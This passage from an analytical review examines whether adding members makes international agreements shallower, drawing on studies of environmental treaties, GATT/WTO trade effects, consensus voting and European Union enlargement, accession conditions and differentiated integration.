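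Gilligan's argument suggests that treaties can also attract reluctant states by giving them lighter obligations. In *Differentiation in Environmental Treaty Making*, Farias and Roger (2023) found that only 6 percent of environmental agreements have provisions that treat developing countries differently. These provisions were more common in larger and more recent agreements. The count leaves out some kinds of differentiated obligation, such as separate quotas for rich countries, but it suggests that Gilligan's solution is less common in environmental treaties than the famous examples imply.

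### Trade agreements and regional organizations

Chacha and Nussipov tested the trade-off on 234 trade agreements. They separated three situations: several states writing their first agreement together, states writing a follow-up to an earlier agreement, and a regional bloc making a deal with an outside country.

Researchers found the trade-off between breadth and depth only in first agreements, where larger groups agreed on less. They explain its absence from follow-up agreements by arguing that states learn from the first one and can then cooperate more deeply. When a bloc negotiates with an outsider, its institutions have already narrowed the differences among its members, so the talks resemble a negotiation between two parties, however many states the bloc contains.

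Selection could produce the same pattern. A large group that can't work together is unlikely to write a second agreement, so the large groups that do are the ones that were already compatible. The difference matters to governments choosing how to begin. If states learn, a large group can start with a shallow agreement and deepen it later. But if only compatible groups reach a second agreement, many large groups that start this way will never deepen their cooperation.

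*Depth, ambition and width in regional economic organizations* (Slapin and Gray, 2014) found no relationship between the number of members in these organizations and how deeply they cooperate, as measured by a survey of experts. Larger organizations did have more ambitious goals and covered more subjects, which Slapin and Gray think may explain why people believe there is a trade-off between breadth and depth. An organization with thirty members and ambitious goals can look like a failure beside one with five members and modest goals, even if both achieve the same amount.

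This result may not conflict with the one for first trade agreements. The survey covers what organizations do once they are operating, and by then their members may have written several agreements. Members of a regional organization also have more in common than a random group of the same size, so adding another neighbour may hardly widen the spread of preferences.

### Measuring depth by trade

All of these studies compare different agreements. Bearce and colleagues instead followed the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), as their membership grew. They asked how much more two countries trade when both are members, and whether this effect shrinks as more countries join.

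In its simplest form, a gravity model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. If two members of an agreement trade more than the model predicts, the agreement may be the reason. The extra trade is therefore a measure of the agreement's depth in practice, without anyone having to score the treaty's text.

Bearce and colleagues analysed 681,086 observations between 1948 and 2012, each of them one country's imports from another in one year. Instead of entering size and distance directly, they gave every pair of countries its own baseline, which accounts for distance, language and shared history. Every importer and every exporter also has a separate baseline for each year, which accounts for booms, recessions and changes of government. There are more than 45,000 of these baselines. The core of the model is:

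ln(imports) = B₁ × J + B₂ × J × ln(n) + baselines + other terms

J is 1 if both countries are members and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of members. The effect of shared membership is B₁ + B₂ × ln(n). If B₂ is negative, the effect shrinks as the organization grows.

In the 2021 draft, B₁ for the GATT is 0.33 and B₂ is −0.06. With ten members, the number that had formally joined by the middle of 1948, the effect is 0.33 − 0.06 × 2.30, or 0.19. The model uses the logarithm of imports, so members traded about 21 percent more with each other (e^0.19 = 1.21). At sixty members the effect falls to about 9 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

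The version published in *Political Research Quarterly* confirms these turning points. Bearce and colleagues report that the GATT's effect on trade became insignificant at roughly 60 members, around 1964. The WTO began in 1995 with 98 members and an effect of 0.40, or about 49 percent more trade, which became insignificant at about 148 members, in 2005. The 0.40 figure is doubtful because the coefficients printed in the draft give 0.67 at 98 members, but the effect declines on either figure.

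The results also depend on the statistical method. The main method uses logarithms and drops very small trade flows. Poisson estimation, a common alternative, keeps these small flows and pairs of countries that don't trade with each other, and it gives more weight to large flows. Bearce and colleagues also tried a simpler model on another dataset, which counts countries that took part in the GATT or WTO without being formal members.

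| Method | GATT | WTO |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Effect fades by about 60 members | Effect fades by about 148 members |
| Poisson estimation | No reliable effect at any size | Effect fades by about 125 to 135 members |
| Simpler model, wider definition of members | Effect shrinks but never disappears | Effect fades by about 134 members |

The decline in the WTO's effect on trade appears with all three methods. The decline in the GATT's effect does not appear with Poisson estimation, which finds no positive effect to begin with. Without the terms for the number of members, Poisson estimation even suggests that the GATT reduced trade between its members. Bearce and colleagues call this result implausible and have no theory to explain it.

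### Consensus and the veto

Bearce and colleagues blame the decline mostly on consensus decision-making. The 1947 agreement allowed majority voting, but members soon began deciding only when nobody objected, so each new member gained a veto, whatever its size.

Suppose any member can block a proposal, and each has a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The proposal would pass 79 percent of the time with 23 members, 55 percent with 60, and 23 percent with 148. Real governments don't object independently, and small ones may give way to large ones, but more members still mean more chances for somebody to object.

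This explains why a growing organization would find it harder to adopt new rules, but it is less clear why the existing rules would lose their effect. In the model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, a unanimity rule protects the founders, because newcomers can't loosen the treaty without the founders' consent.

A treaty's depth on paper can differ from its depth in practice. As governments replaced tariffs with other kinds of protection, such as subsidies, members of a trade agreement could tighten the rules on these only by consensus. The text could therefore stay as strict as ever while trade became less free than intended.

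Consensus also weakened enforcement. When a member complained that another had broken the rules, a panel investigated, but its report took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser. Some governments blocked reports, and others delayed the appointment of a panel. Panels learned to write cautiously. Research that Bearce and colleagues cite found that members complied fully with only two-fifths of the rulings in favour of a complainant, and not at all with nearly a third.

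By the late 1970s the trade lawyer John Jackson was describing a "near breakdown" of the institutions behind world trade. In 1983 Thomas Graham wrote that the GATT's 88 members were harder to manage than the 24 "mostly like-minded governments" that had drawn it up.

But governments did deepen the GATT once it was large. The Uruguay Round of negotiations began in 1986 and took more than eight years. It created the WTO, extended the rules to services and intellectual property, and ended the losing side's power to block a dispute panel's report. Bearce and colleagues attribute the agreement to pressure from the United States and the European Community. The GATT's large size made deepening slow and dependent on powerful members.

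The next round began in 2001 and ended in 2015 without an overall agreement. Members had to accept the whole package or nothing, so a dispute over one subject could hold up all the others. *Utilization of Plurilateral Agreements and Their Limitations* (Nakatomi, 2025) describes WTO rule-making by consensus as stagnant and attributes this to a larger and more varied membership, more complex conflicts of interest, and governments' growing concern with economic security. The last two could have caused trouble in a smaller organization too.

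The best-known recent veto came from a founding member of the WTO, the United States, and had little to do with new members. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, has seven seats and needs three judges to decide a case. Any WTO member can block an appointment, and the United States did so repeatedly until only one judge remained in December 2019. It could have done this under the same rule in a WTO of twenty members.

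The veto may also be worth less to governments than one would expect. When Bernauer and colleagues added voting rules to their model of environmental treaties, they found no sign that states were more willing to join a treaty that required unanimity. If that is also true of trade, a trade organization could give up consensus without losing many members. But ratifying a treaty is different from giving up a veto one already has, and existing members would have to agree to the change by consensus.

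### Other explanations for the decline

Membership of the GATT and the WTO mostly rose from year to year, so anything else that changed steadily over time could look like an effect of size. For example, negotiators may have dealt with the easy tariffs first, or an agreement may produce most of its benefits in its early years. To check this, Bearce and colleagues added each organization's age to the model. Both organizations still showed a decline with size, though the GATT's became steeper and the WTO's less steep.

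The check helps, but its value is limited because the study has only one membership total for each year, despite covering hundreds of thousands of trade flows. The WTO results therefore rest on eighteen totals, from 1995 to 2012. With so few totals, most of them higher than the year before, it is hard to separate the effect of membership growth from the passage of time.

The early WTO figures are also partly an artefact. Membership fell in 1995 because some GATT members had not yet ratified the new agreement, and it did not return to the 1994 level until 1997. Much of the WTO's growth in its first two years therefore came from old GATT members ratifying the agreement, which did not widen the range of interests represented. Yet the WTO appears most effective in these years, and the estimated decline depends heavily on them.

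The average effect of an agreement can also fall when new members join, even if the effect on its founders stays the same. Suppose ten founders trade 20 percent more with one another because of an agreement. Ten other countries then join, and their trade with every other member rises by only 5 percent. Twenty members make 190 pairs, of which only 45 consist of two founders, so the average effect falls from 20 percent to 8.6 percent.

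In that example, the newcomers have not led any existing member to change its policy, so by Gilligan's definition there is no trade-off. The country baselines don't remove this problem, because they adjust for how much a country trades in general, not for how much it gains from membership. An estimate of how trade among the founders alone changed as others joined would be more informative.

Finally, the model compares members with outsiders, and few outsiders were left by the 2000s. A smaller comparison group makes the estimate less precise, so an effect can become statistically insignificant partly for lack of data. At 148 members, the draft's coefficients still imply about 6 percent more trade.

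In the same regressions, Bearce and colleagues find that a typical preferential trade agreement, which usually has far fewer members than the GATT, raises trade between its members by about 50 percent, compared with an average of 7 percent for the GATT. They suggest that governments turned to these smaller agreements because the GATT could not give them the depth they wanted. But governments tend to sign such agreements with the partners they most want to trade with, so size alone may not explain the difference.

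### Which claim each study tests

The four main studies do not contradict one another as much as their conclusions suggest, because they test different claims.

| Study | What it compares | Claim it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downs, Rocke and Barsoom | Treaties of similar final size that grew by different routes | Large agreements become deeper if they start small | Supported, but by only twenty treaties |
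| Bernauer and colleagues | Ratifications of treaties with different terms | Small groups can agree on more than large ones (indirectly) | Some support for targets, none for monitoring or enforcement |
| Chacha and Nussipov | Trade agreements among groups of different sizes | Small groups can agree on more than large ones | Supported for first agreements only |
| Bearce and colleagues | Two organizations as they grow | Adding members makes an agreement shallower | Supported for the WTO; for the GATT it depends on the method |

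The claim that starting small leads to a deeper final agreement matters most to governments choosing a founding group, but it has the least evidence. Neither the trade-off in first agreements nor the WTO's decline can supply that evidence, because both could be real even if starting small made no difference to the depth of the final agreement.

A better test would record who founded each treaty, when the others joined, and how deep the treaty was at each stage. It would also compare treaties by voting rule, which none of the four studies does in this way. If the voting model is right, the advantage of starting small should be largest in treaties that need unanimity, smaller under a two-thirds rule, and temporary under simple majority. There is no obvious reason for the advantage to follow that order if selection explains it.

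## Whether the European Union became shallower as it grew

The history of the European Union looks a lot like the strategy that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe. Six willing states founded it, and another twenty-two joined between 1973 and 2013. The Union's powers have grown too, even though people often assume that adding members ("widening") gets in the way of adding powers ("deepening").

| Year | Members | Change in membership | Main treaties that took effect before the next change |
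|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 6 | Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands found the Community | Rome (1958) |
| 1973 | 9 | Britain, Denmark and Ireland join | None |
| 1981 | 10 | Greece joins | None |
| 1986 | 12 | Portugal and Spain join | Single European Act (1987), Maastricht (1993) |
| 1995 | 15 | Austria, Finland and Sweden join | Amsterdam (1999), Nice (2003) |
| 2004 | 25 | Ten states join, eight of them post-communist | None |
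| 2007 | 27 | Bulgaria and Romania join | Lisbon (2009) |
| 2013 | 28 | Croatia joins | None |
| 2020 | 27 | Britain leaves | None so far |

The treaties changed what the Union could do and who decided. In *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, Tsebelis and Garrett study how the treaties altered relations between the national governments, which vote in the Council of Ministers, and three supranational institutions: the Commission, the Court of Justice and the European Parliament. The Single European Act, for example, extended the Community's powers over environmental and social policy and let governments settle more matters by majority vote. The Maastricht Treaty gave the Parliament a share in deciding some laws.

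Widening and deepening have both since slowed. No country has joined since Croatia, and EPC's *Beyond confederation* (2025) criticizes leaders for promising to widen and deepen in parallel but doing neither. Montenegro, the most advanced candidate, might finish its negotiations in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Bruegel's *Is EU enlargement merit-based or politically driven?* (2026).

### Why both could grow together

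The table can't show whether enlargement helped or hindered integration, because we can't observe how the Union would have developed had it not enlarged. The original six members might have integrated much further by themselves, or they might have stopped at a customs union.

Writers such as Kahler and Ungerer expected larger groups to have more varied preferences and to find bargaining more difficult. Six governments make 15 pairs that might need to settle a difference, and 27 governments make 351. If they are right, the Union deepened in spite of its enlargements and would be deeper today without them.

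The economist Richard Baldwin argued that causation runs the other way, with depth attracting applicants. When members remove trade barriers among themselves, exporters outside lose sales to rivals inside and press their own governments to join. Each accession enlarges the market that the remaining outsiders are missing, so more of them apply. On this account, the Union would widen after it deepened even if every new member made it a little harder to run.

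Pahre argued that adding members raises the demand for depth. For instance, a common product standard is worth more to a manufacturer when it opens twelve markets instead of six.

These explanations could all be partly right. Timing may not separate Baldwin's, in which deepening comes first, from Pahre's, in which it comes second, because governments know years in advance that new members are coming and can act before they join. Maurits van der Veen, in a collection edited by Kelemen, Menon and Slapin, *The European Union: Integration and Enlargement* (2014), argues that existing members deepen the Union before an enlargement because they expect the newcomers to vote against deepening afterwards. Van der Veen's two cases are the Hague summit of 1969, held before Britain joined, and the treaty negotiations of 1991, held before the enlargement of 1995.

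Ordinary lawmaking shows traces of the same behaviour. Hertz and Leuffen (2009), in *Gridlock after Enlargement?*, counted the laws the Union adopted each month from 1976 to 2008. The busiest month was December 1985, just before Spain and Portugal joined. In the month before the May 2004 enlargement, the Union adopted about 3.7 times as many laws as their model would otherwise predict.

Rushing to pass laws before an enlargement makes the enlargement look more harmful than it was, because some laws that would have passed afterwards have already passed. This rush also lets a planned enlargement deepen the union without any contribution from the newcomers. Under the 1998 model, founders should similarly settle the treaty level before reluctant states get a vote.

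### How gridlock might lead to deeper integration

Kelemen, Menon and Slapin (2014) argue in *Wider and deeper?* that enlargement can deepen the Union in the long run even if it paralyses the Council.

According to this argument, the effect of enlargement depends on the new member's preferences. A state whose preferences lie among those of existing members has little effect on lawmaking when it joins. If the state is more reluctant than any existing member, it becomes harder to find enough votes for new laws, so proposals stall.

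Stalled lawmaking then gives the Court and the Commission more freedom. A government that dislikes a court ruling or a Commission decision can try to reverse it by changing the law, but it needs other governments' votes. If the governments can't agree, the ruling or decision stands. Kelemen and colleagues expect the Court and the Commission to use this freedom to deepen integration, because both want more of it than most governments do.

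Meanwhile, the backlog of proposals builds pressure to reform the voting rules. In a passage that openDemocracy's *The EU* quotes, the three scholars call this pressure functional, meaning that governments change the rules because the old ones no longer work. The new rules make it easier to pass laws, including ones that deepen the Union.

The voting model from earlier sections shows a gap in the claim about courts. Suppose six members have ideal points of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, where lower numbers mean deeper cooperation, and four votes can overturn a ruling. A court that wants as much depth as possible can set the level of cooperation at 30, because only three states would vote for something looser.

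Three reluctant states then join, with ideal points of 70, 80 and 90, and overturning a ruling now takes six votes out of nine. Six states want something looser than 30, which is enough to overturn a ruling at that level, so the court has to retreat to 40. The stable range has grown from 10 points (30 to 40) to 20 points (40 to 60). Gridlock has increased, as Kelemen and colleagues expect, but all the added range is at shallower levels. Under unanimity, the newcomers would not change how deep the court could go, because the most willing state could already protect any ruling it liked.

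So the argument depends on something the model leaves out. Reversing a ruling takes time and bargaining, which may be harder to organize among 27 governments than among six, even when the votes exist. New members may also be reluctant on one subject and willing on another. And when governments fail to write a law, they leave the question to judges. In 1979, when common product rules still needed unanimity, the Court ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol. The ruling opened markets that governments had failed to open by agreement. But unanimity had often caused deadlock among the original six too, so it is hard to credit the ruling to enlargement.

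*Why widening makes deepening* (Heidbreder, 2014) describes a more direct way for the Commission to gain power. Before the eastern enlargement, governments let it supervise the candidates in areas where it had no such authority over members. These special powers should have ended when the candidates joined, but in some policy areas they continued. Nobody planned this, and whether a power survived depended largely on the kind of policy. In a chapter of *The European Union*, Lisa Conant argues that the prospect of admitting new and possibly unstable democracies also led the Union to commit more strongly to protecting human rights within its own members, although she found serious shortcomings in how it promoted them.

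The claim about reform has broader support. Nugent (2015) concludes in *Enlargements and Their Impact on EU Governance and Decision-Making* that every enlargement except the first helped improve the Union's ability to make decisions by prompting changes to the treaties and other rules.

Treaty changes need every member's consent, and it is less clear why a reluctant state would agree to changes that make it easier for others to outvote it. Britain accepted more majority voting in the Single European Act largely because it wanted the single market, which governments could not have built while each had a veto over every rule. A reluctant state that wants nothing from new laws would not have that reason to agree.

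Timing is another difficulty for the theory. Fourteen years passed between the first enlargement and the Single European Act, and if deepening can follow gridlock after any delay, almost any history fits. The period since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009 is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the Union has had no major new treaty despite frequent complaints about its decision-making.

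### What trade among the members shows

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom tried to measure the Union's depth year by year, using trade among 21 industrial countries from 1953 to 1992. They found that cooperation among members deepened in all but four of 34 years, though more slowly after the first enlargement.

At face value, the result counts against the claim that the Union became shallower as it grew. But enlargement could still have left the Union less deep than it would otherwise have been. If the founding states were growing more willing to cooperate and the newcomers held them back, one would expect depth to keep rising, but more slowly.

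Trade growth is a weak measure of depth, however, because firms take years to respond to new rules. Suppose members abolish all tariffs among themselves in one year, and trade then grows by an extra 4 percent a year for a decade as firms find customers and build factories. Trade growth would then show ten years of deepening, although the governments changed the rules only once.

Worldwide tariff cuts under the GATT reduced the advantage of Community membership, so members might have traded more with outsiders without loosening any of their own rules. Trade is also a poor measure of the powers of the Court or the Parliament, or of the environmental and social policy that the Single European Act added, so it can miss real changes in those areas.

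The slowdown has other possible causes. The original six had removed the tariffs among themselves by 1968, so the easiest gains had been made before Britain joined. The first enlargement also came in the same year as the first oil crisis, and trade figures can't easily separate the effects of the two. Nugent, looking at institutions instead of trade, also treats the first enlargement as the exception.

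The European Union's record could not test the main claim of the 1998 paper, even with a perfect measure of depth, because the Union is a single organization with a single history.

### When governments change their minds

Members' preferences can change even when no new country joins. Suppose three members have ideal points of 20, 30 and 40 on a policy scale. Admitting a state at 50 widens the spread from 20 points to 30, but so does an election that moves the first member from 20 to 10. The Union's 27 members each hold a national election every four or five years, which makes about six a year in total, while the Union has enlarged only seven times since 1958.

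Schneider (2014), in *Domestic Politics and the Widening-Deepening Trade-Off in the European Union*, analysed negotiations over the Union's budget from 1977 to 2006. When the parties in power across Europe moved further apart, governments became less willing to contribute to the Union. These increases in disagreement came from changes of government in member states, not from enlargement.

This partly supports the usual argument for a trade-off, since more varied preferences did reduce cooperation, but it undermines the claim that enlargement is the main reason preferences vary.

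The study may understate the effect of the eastern enlargement, because it ends less than three years after the eastern states joined and party differences are only one kind of disagreement. A poor country and a rich one can both have conservative governments and still want different budgets, because one expects to receive money and the other to pay. Toshkov (2017), in *The impact of the Eastern enlargement on the decision-making capacity*, found that in later votes the main division among governments was roughly between net contributors to the budget and net recipients.

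Schneider's result also poses a problem for the strategy of admitting the most willing states first. The 1998 model ranks states, but a state's willingness depends on its government, and elections can replace a willing government within a few years of its signing the treaty.

### Lawmaking before and after 2004

Before the eastern enlargement, some theorists expected lawmaking to become very difficult. Baldwin and Widgrén, whose figures Hertz and Leuffen use, calculated what share of all possible combinations of governments' votes for and against a proposal would pass it. The share was 7.8 percent with 15 members. Under the same voting rules, it would fall to 2.8 percent with 25 members. The Nice rules would raise it to 3.6 percent, and adding Bulgaria and Romania would then lower it to 2.1 percent.

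The calculation treats each government as equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, but the Commission drafts proposals with the governments' views in mind. *Legislative activity and gridlock in the European Union* (Crombez and Hix, 2015) instead links the amount of legislation to the range of existing policies that nobody has the votes to change, much like the stable range in the 1998 model. On this account, that range depends on what the governments and institutions want and which procedure they use, so a new member can cause gridlock but doesn't have to.

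Hertz and Leuffen found a much smaller effect than the voting calculation implied. After controlling for the time trend, treaty changes and the number of proposals, they found that each additional member was associated with about 2.1 percent fewer acts. At that rate, ten new members would reduce output by about 19 percent. They found no sign that the calculated share of winning combinations affected total output.

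Even the 2.1 percent depends on including a time trend. Without it, the estimated effect of membership changed direction and was no longer statistically significant. The data cover 393 months but only six different membership totals, each higher than the last, so the study has the same weakness as the WTO study.

Toshkov compared four five-year periods. The Council's figures in the table include acts it adopted jointly with the Parliament. Regulations apply directly in every member state, directives set goals that each state must write into its own law, and most decisions are administrative acts with narrower reach.

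| Five years from July | Council regulations | Council directives | Council decisions | Commission regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,275 | 247 | 856 | 11,994 |
| 1999 | 827 | 276 | 1,131 | 11,667 |
| 2004 | 854 | 220 | 1,340 | 7,749 |
| 2009 | 876 | 206 | 1,815 | 5,696 |

The number of Council regulations fell sharply, but the fall came before 2004. Regulations and directives together came to 1,103 in the five years before the eastern enlargement, 1,074 in the five years after it and 1,082 in the next five. The total barely changed even though ten states joined at once and a rush of legislation in April 2004 had raised the first figure.

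Toshkov writes that the Union produced more legislation after 2004 than in the ten years before. This is true of the Council's acts, but only because the number of decisions increased. The Commission's regulations fell by about half between the second period and the last. That drop does not support the idea that gridlock in the Council shifts power to administrators. It does not refute the idea either, because the Lisbon Treaty introduced new types of Commission act and a count weights routine and important regulations equally.

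Hertz and Leuffen disagree with Toshkov less about the number of laws than about what to compare it with. Hertz and Leuffen assume an upward trend in their model because the Union was taking on new subjects, so a flat total looks like a loss. Toshkov compares the totals directly and sees no loss. Nugent sees a decline in output but attributes it to causes other than enlargement.

The findings on speed conflict more plainly. Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too big to run?*, analysed all the directives, regulations and decisions that the Commission submitted between 1976 and 2006, and found that a larger membership slowed lawmaking. Toshkov examined proposals from July 1994 to the end of 2012 that needed the agreement of both the Council and the Parliament. For all types of act taken together, the time to adoption was about the same before and after the May 2004 enlargement. Directives passed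 faster after it, with more than 60 percent becoming law within two years of being proposed, compared with slightly less than half before.

Both studies could be right. The earlier one covers several enlargements but only the first two years after the eastern enlargement, when governments were still getting used to working together. Toshkov's simpler comparison captures everything that changed around 2004, including the growing use of early deals with the Parliament. If enlargement slowed lawmaking and those deals sped it up, the two effects could cancel out. If governments adopted the deals partly because there were so many of them, the faster procedure would itself be an effect of enlargement, as Kelemen and colleagues' argument about reform would suggest.

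### What the new members changed

The content of EU laws could have changed even though the EU kept passing them at a steady rate. Toshkov therefore looked at 115 disputed points on which experts had recorded the positions of at least seven of the twelve states that joined in 2004 and 2007. The new members held similar positions on 79 of these. The final outcome was close to their position in 38 cases and far from it in 37. In 28 cases they all wanted to keep roughly the existing policy, and in 15 of those they failed to protect it.

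Council votes between 2007 and 2015 also show no solid eastern bloc. Four older members, Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark and Austria, were among the countries that most often voted no or abstained. The eastern members formed a distinct group only on the environment. They seldom had enough votes to block a measure by themselves.

Formal votes probably understate governments' influence, since the Commission may avoid proposing laws it expects them to reject. The Union might also have passed as many laws as before while each one changed less. A count of laws would not show this loss of depth.

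Counts of legislation can be misleading, as they are for fisheries. In their earlier paper, Hertz and Leuffen found that each additional member from the "friends of fishing", a group that includes Spain and Portugal, was associated with about 31 percent more fisheries legislation. The type of member mattered more than the number of members. But these countries want to catch more fish, so more legislation doesn't necessarily mean stricter limits.

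### What voters believe

In a 2009 survey that Toshkov cites, 65 percent of Europeans surveyed agreed that bringing in Central and Eastern European countries had made the Union harder to manage. In France and Austria, 78 percent agreed.

Hobolt (2014), in *Ever closer or ever wider?*, analysed surveys from the 27 countries that were then members and found that only about a third of respondents saw a trade-off between widening and deepening the Union. These respondents generally favoured deeper integration and opposed further enlargement. Highly skilled people in the core eurozone countries, who have gained the most from integration, were especially likely to hold both views. They feared that a wider Union would be costly.

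These surveys can't show whether enlargement weakened the Union, and the public is much more pessimistic about its lawmaking than the record justifies. But governments answer to voters when they approve a treaty or admit a member. The citizens most willing to deepen the Union are among those least willing to widen it, which gives their governments a reason to turn down candidates even when the Council could easily absorb them.

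## Entry conditions and different speeds in the European Union

Member governments can admit a candidate to the European Union even if they have doubts about it. The Union makes candidates change their laws before they get a vote. It also lets some members stay out of some policies, and in many fields it has removed the veto that a reluctant member could use.

### Changing before voting

In 1993 the member governments agreed on the Copenhagen criteria for entry. *European Integration in a Time of War* (Ekman, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) summarizes them as the rule of law, democratic government and a market economy strong enough to withstand competition inside the Union. A candidate must also adopt all existing EU law before it joins, apart from negotiated exceptions.

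The European Union's entry conditions resemble sequential construction, because countries that join later accept standards they did not set. But in the model of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, the founders wait while candidates become more willing at their own pace, whereas candidates for the Union change because the members offer them something in return.

In the earlier example, the three founders have a treaty level of 12. Suppose a candidate has an ideal point of 40, and membership is worth 900 a year to it in trade and subsidies. Adopting the founders' standard costs it 784 a year (the gap of 28, squared), so the candidate adopts it and joins. The founders gain a member that meets the standard from its first day. But the new member's ideal point is still 40, and after joining it can vote for a looser standard while keeping the 900.

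A more valuable membership brings about more reform, but the founders learn less from those reforms about what a candidate really wants. If membership is worth 900, every candidate with an ideal point up to 42 will adopt the standard. If it were worth only 50, any candidate with an ideal point above about 19 would refuse.

Reforms may still last, because new courts and regulators gain supporters and firms adapt to the new rules. Chelotti and colleagues also found that governments' speeches moved closer to the Union's positions after their countries joined.

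Before the eastern enlargement, governments disagreed about how strictly to apply the conditions. Ekman and colleagues describe one camp that wanted candidates to complete their reforms before joining, however long it took, and another that would admit states moving in the right direction and grant them temporary exceptions. Governments also disagreed about whether to admit candidates one by one or in groups. The candidates strongly opposed having to compete with each other. Ten states entered together in 2004. This was politically simpler but gave up much of the control that founders have in the 1998 model.

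Entry conditions work only if candidates believe that meeting them will lead to membership. North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005 and changed its name in 2019 to end a dispute with Greece. France then blocked the start of membership talks, and Bulgaria later blocked it over history and language. Governments that see this happen to a neighbour have less reason to pass unpopular reforms.

### Hungary after entry

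Hungary met the conditions and joined in 2004. Viktor Orbán, whose first government had conducted most of the entry talks, returned to power in 2010 and weakened the independence of the courts and the media. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Orbán government delayed sanctions on Russia and aid to Ukraine, and later blocked steps in Ukraine's own entry talks. It could do so because every member state had to agree to these decisions.

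The same politician led Hungary towards membership of the European Union and later resisted the Union from inside. Before Hungary joined in 2004, its governments had to earn membership, and joining removed that incentive. This may explain the change better than the suggestion in The Loop's article that the older members misjudged Hungary from the start.

Hungary then changed course again, and no examination held before it joined in 2004 could have predicted both changes. Péter Magyar replaced Orbán as prime minister in 2026, and in October the Union opened two more of the six "clusters" of related chapters in Ukraine's negotiations, according to Euronews' *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto* (2026). In November Hungary agreed to withdraw its objections to the last two clusters, according to diplomats cited in Republika English's *Hungary plans to withdraw its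 blockade of Ukraine's EU accession talks* (2026).

Hungary's vetoes also don't fit the voting model neatly. In the earlier example of a club whose members choose its later members, the newcomers wanted to admit the next candidate sooner, whereas Hungary kept one out. A veto over admissions is also useful for bargaining about other things. In December 2023, the day before leaders met to decide whether to open talks with Ukraine, the Commission released about €10 billion of EU money that it had withheld from Hungary. The Commission said it did so because Hungary had reformed its courts, but critics saw the money as payment for Orbán's consent. Orbán left the room while the other leaders approved the talks.

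The Union's formal remedy for such a member is Article 7 of its main treaty, which allows governments to suspend a state's voting rights. All the other governments must first agree that the state has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values, so two backsliding members can shield each other from suspension. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in 2018, but for years Poland's government, which faced a similar procedure, promised to protect Hungary.

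Freezing money was easier because it required only a qualified majority. Governments suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds in 2022. The Union had tried the milder method of monitoring with Bulgaria and Romania, which joined in 2007 with unfinished reforms. Ekman and colleagues note that this monitoring lasted until 2023.

Backsliding also happens in older member states. Ekman and colleagues point out that Eurosceptic and right-wing populist parties exist in every member state, including the six founders, which never had to pass an entry test.

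### Members at different speeds

Differentiated integration means that an EU law or treaty does not apply equally to all members. Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2017), in *Eastern enlargement and differentiated integration*, describe it as a way out of deadlock when governments differ too much to agree on uniform rules. EU leaders openly accepted the idea in June 2014, when they declared that the goal of an ever closer union "allows for different paths of integration for different countries" (quoted in Jacques Delors Institute, 2015).

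States end up outside a policy for different reasons. *Explaining differentiation in European Union treaties* (Winzen and Schimmelfennig, 2016) found that when governments negotiate deeper treaties, states with strong national identities threaten to block them and win exemptions in return. Denmark kept its own currency this way. When the Union enlarges, however, the older members worry about economic competition and weak administrations, so they restrict the rights of poor newcomers. After 2004, for example, they could keep workers from the new eastern members out of their labour markets for up to seven years.

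Gilligan's solution to the trade-off resembles the Danish exemption, in which a reluctant state takes on fewer obligations and the others go ahead. The limits on eastern workers protected the older members from the costs of enlargement. They may have been necessary to get the enlargement approved, but they gave the newcomers fewer benefits without reducing their obligations.

In a 2014 study in *The European Union*, the collection on widening and deepening, Frank Schimmelfennig examines whether enlargement leads to discrimination against newcomers or equal treatment. Schimmelfennig and Winzen's later working paper, *Eastern Enlargement and Differentiated Integration*, describes temporary differences followed by equal treatment as the usual pattern. In the published version, they conclude that the eastern members were moving towards normal membership.

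Later entries to two of the Union's most demanding policies, the Schengen area and the euro, mostly support that conclusion. Schengen removes routine checks at internal borders, and the euro replaces national currencies.

| State | Joined the Union | Joined Schengen | Adopted the euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 2004 | 2007 | 2007 |
| Malta | 2004 | 2007 | 2008 |
| Slovakia | 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
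| Estonia | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 |
| Latvia | 2004 | 2007 | 2014 |
| Lithuania | 2004 | 2007 | 2015 |
| Cyprus | 2004 | Not by the start of 2026 | 2008 |
| Czechia, Hungary, Poland | 2004 | 2007 | Not by the start of 2026 |
| Bulgaria | 2007 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Romania | 2007 | 2025 | Not by the start of 2026 |
| Croatia | 2013 | 2023 | 2023 |

By the start of 2026, twelve of these thirteen states were in Schengen and nine used the euro. Wealth doesn't explain which states remain outside. Bulgaria, for many years the Union's poorest member, has adopted the euro, while the much richer Czechia has not. Some states did not choose to wait. The Commission judged Bulgaria and Romania ready for Schengen in 2011, but each existing member had a veto, and it took them fourteen more years to join fully.

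Schimmelfennig and Tekin (2023), in *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union*, see a general decline in how much integration differs among member states. They say this is because exemptions dating from the eastern enlargement have expired, Britain has left, and there have been no new treaties or members. If the lack of new members is part of the cause, integration may become more uneven again once the Union enlarges.

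### Small groups inside the Union

All euro members have the same obligations, but only some EU states are members, so the euro is probably the Union's closest match to the 1998 model. It began with eleven members in 1999 and had twenty-one by 2026.

EU law also has a general method for starting small, called enhanced cooperation. A group of at least nine members may adopt a law that binds only those members. The others can attend the discussions but cannot vote, and any that join later must accept what the participants have already decided. Reluctant states therefore cannot weaken the first rules. Twenty states used this method to create the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, and four more had joined by the end of 2024.

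A small group can still fail to agree. In 2013 eleven governments obtained permission to tax financial transactions together. The Jacques Delors Institute's 2015 survey of the Union's inner groups still listed a launch date of 1 January 2016, but the governments never settled on a tax. All eleven were willing to have one, but they disagreed about which transactions to cover and feared losing business to London or another untaxed market outside the group, where trading could easily have moved.

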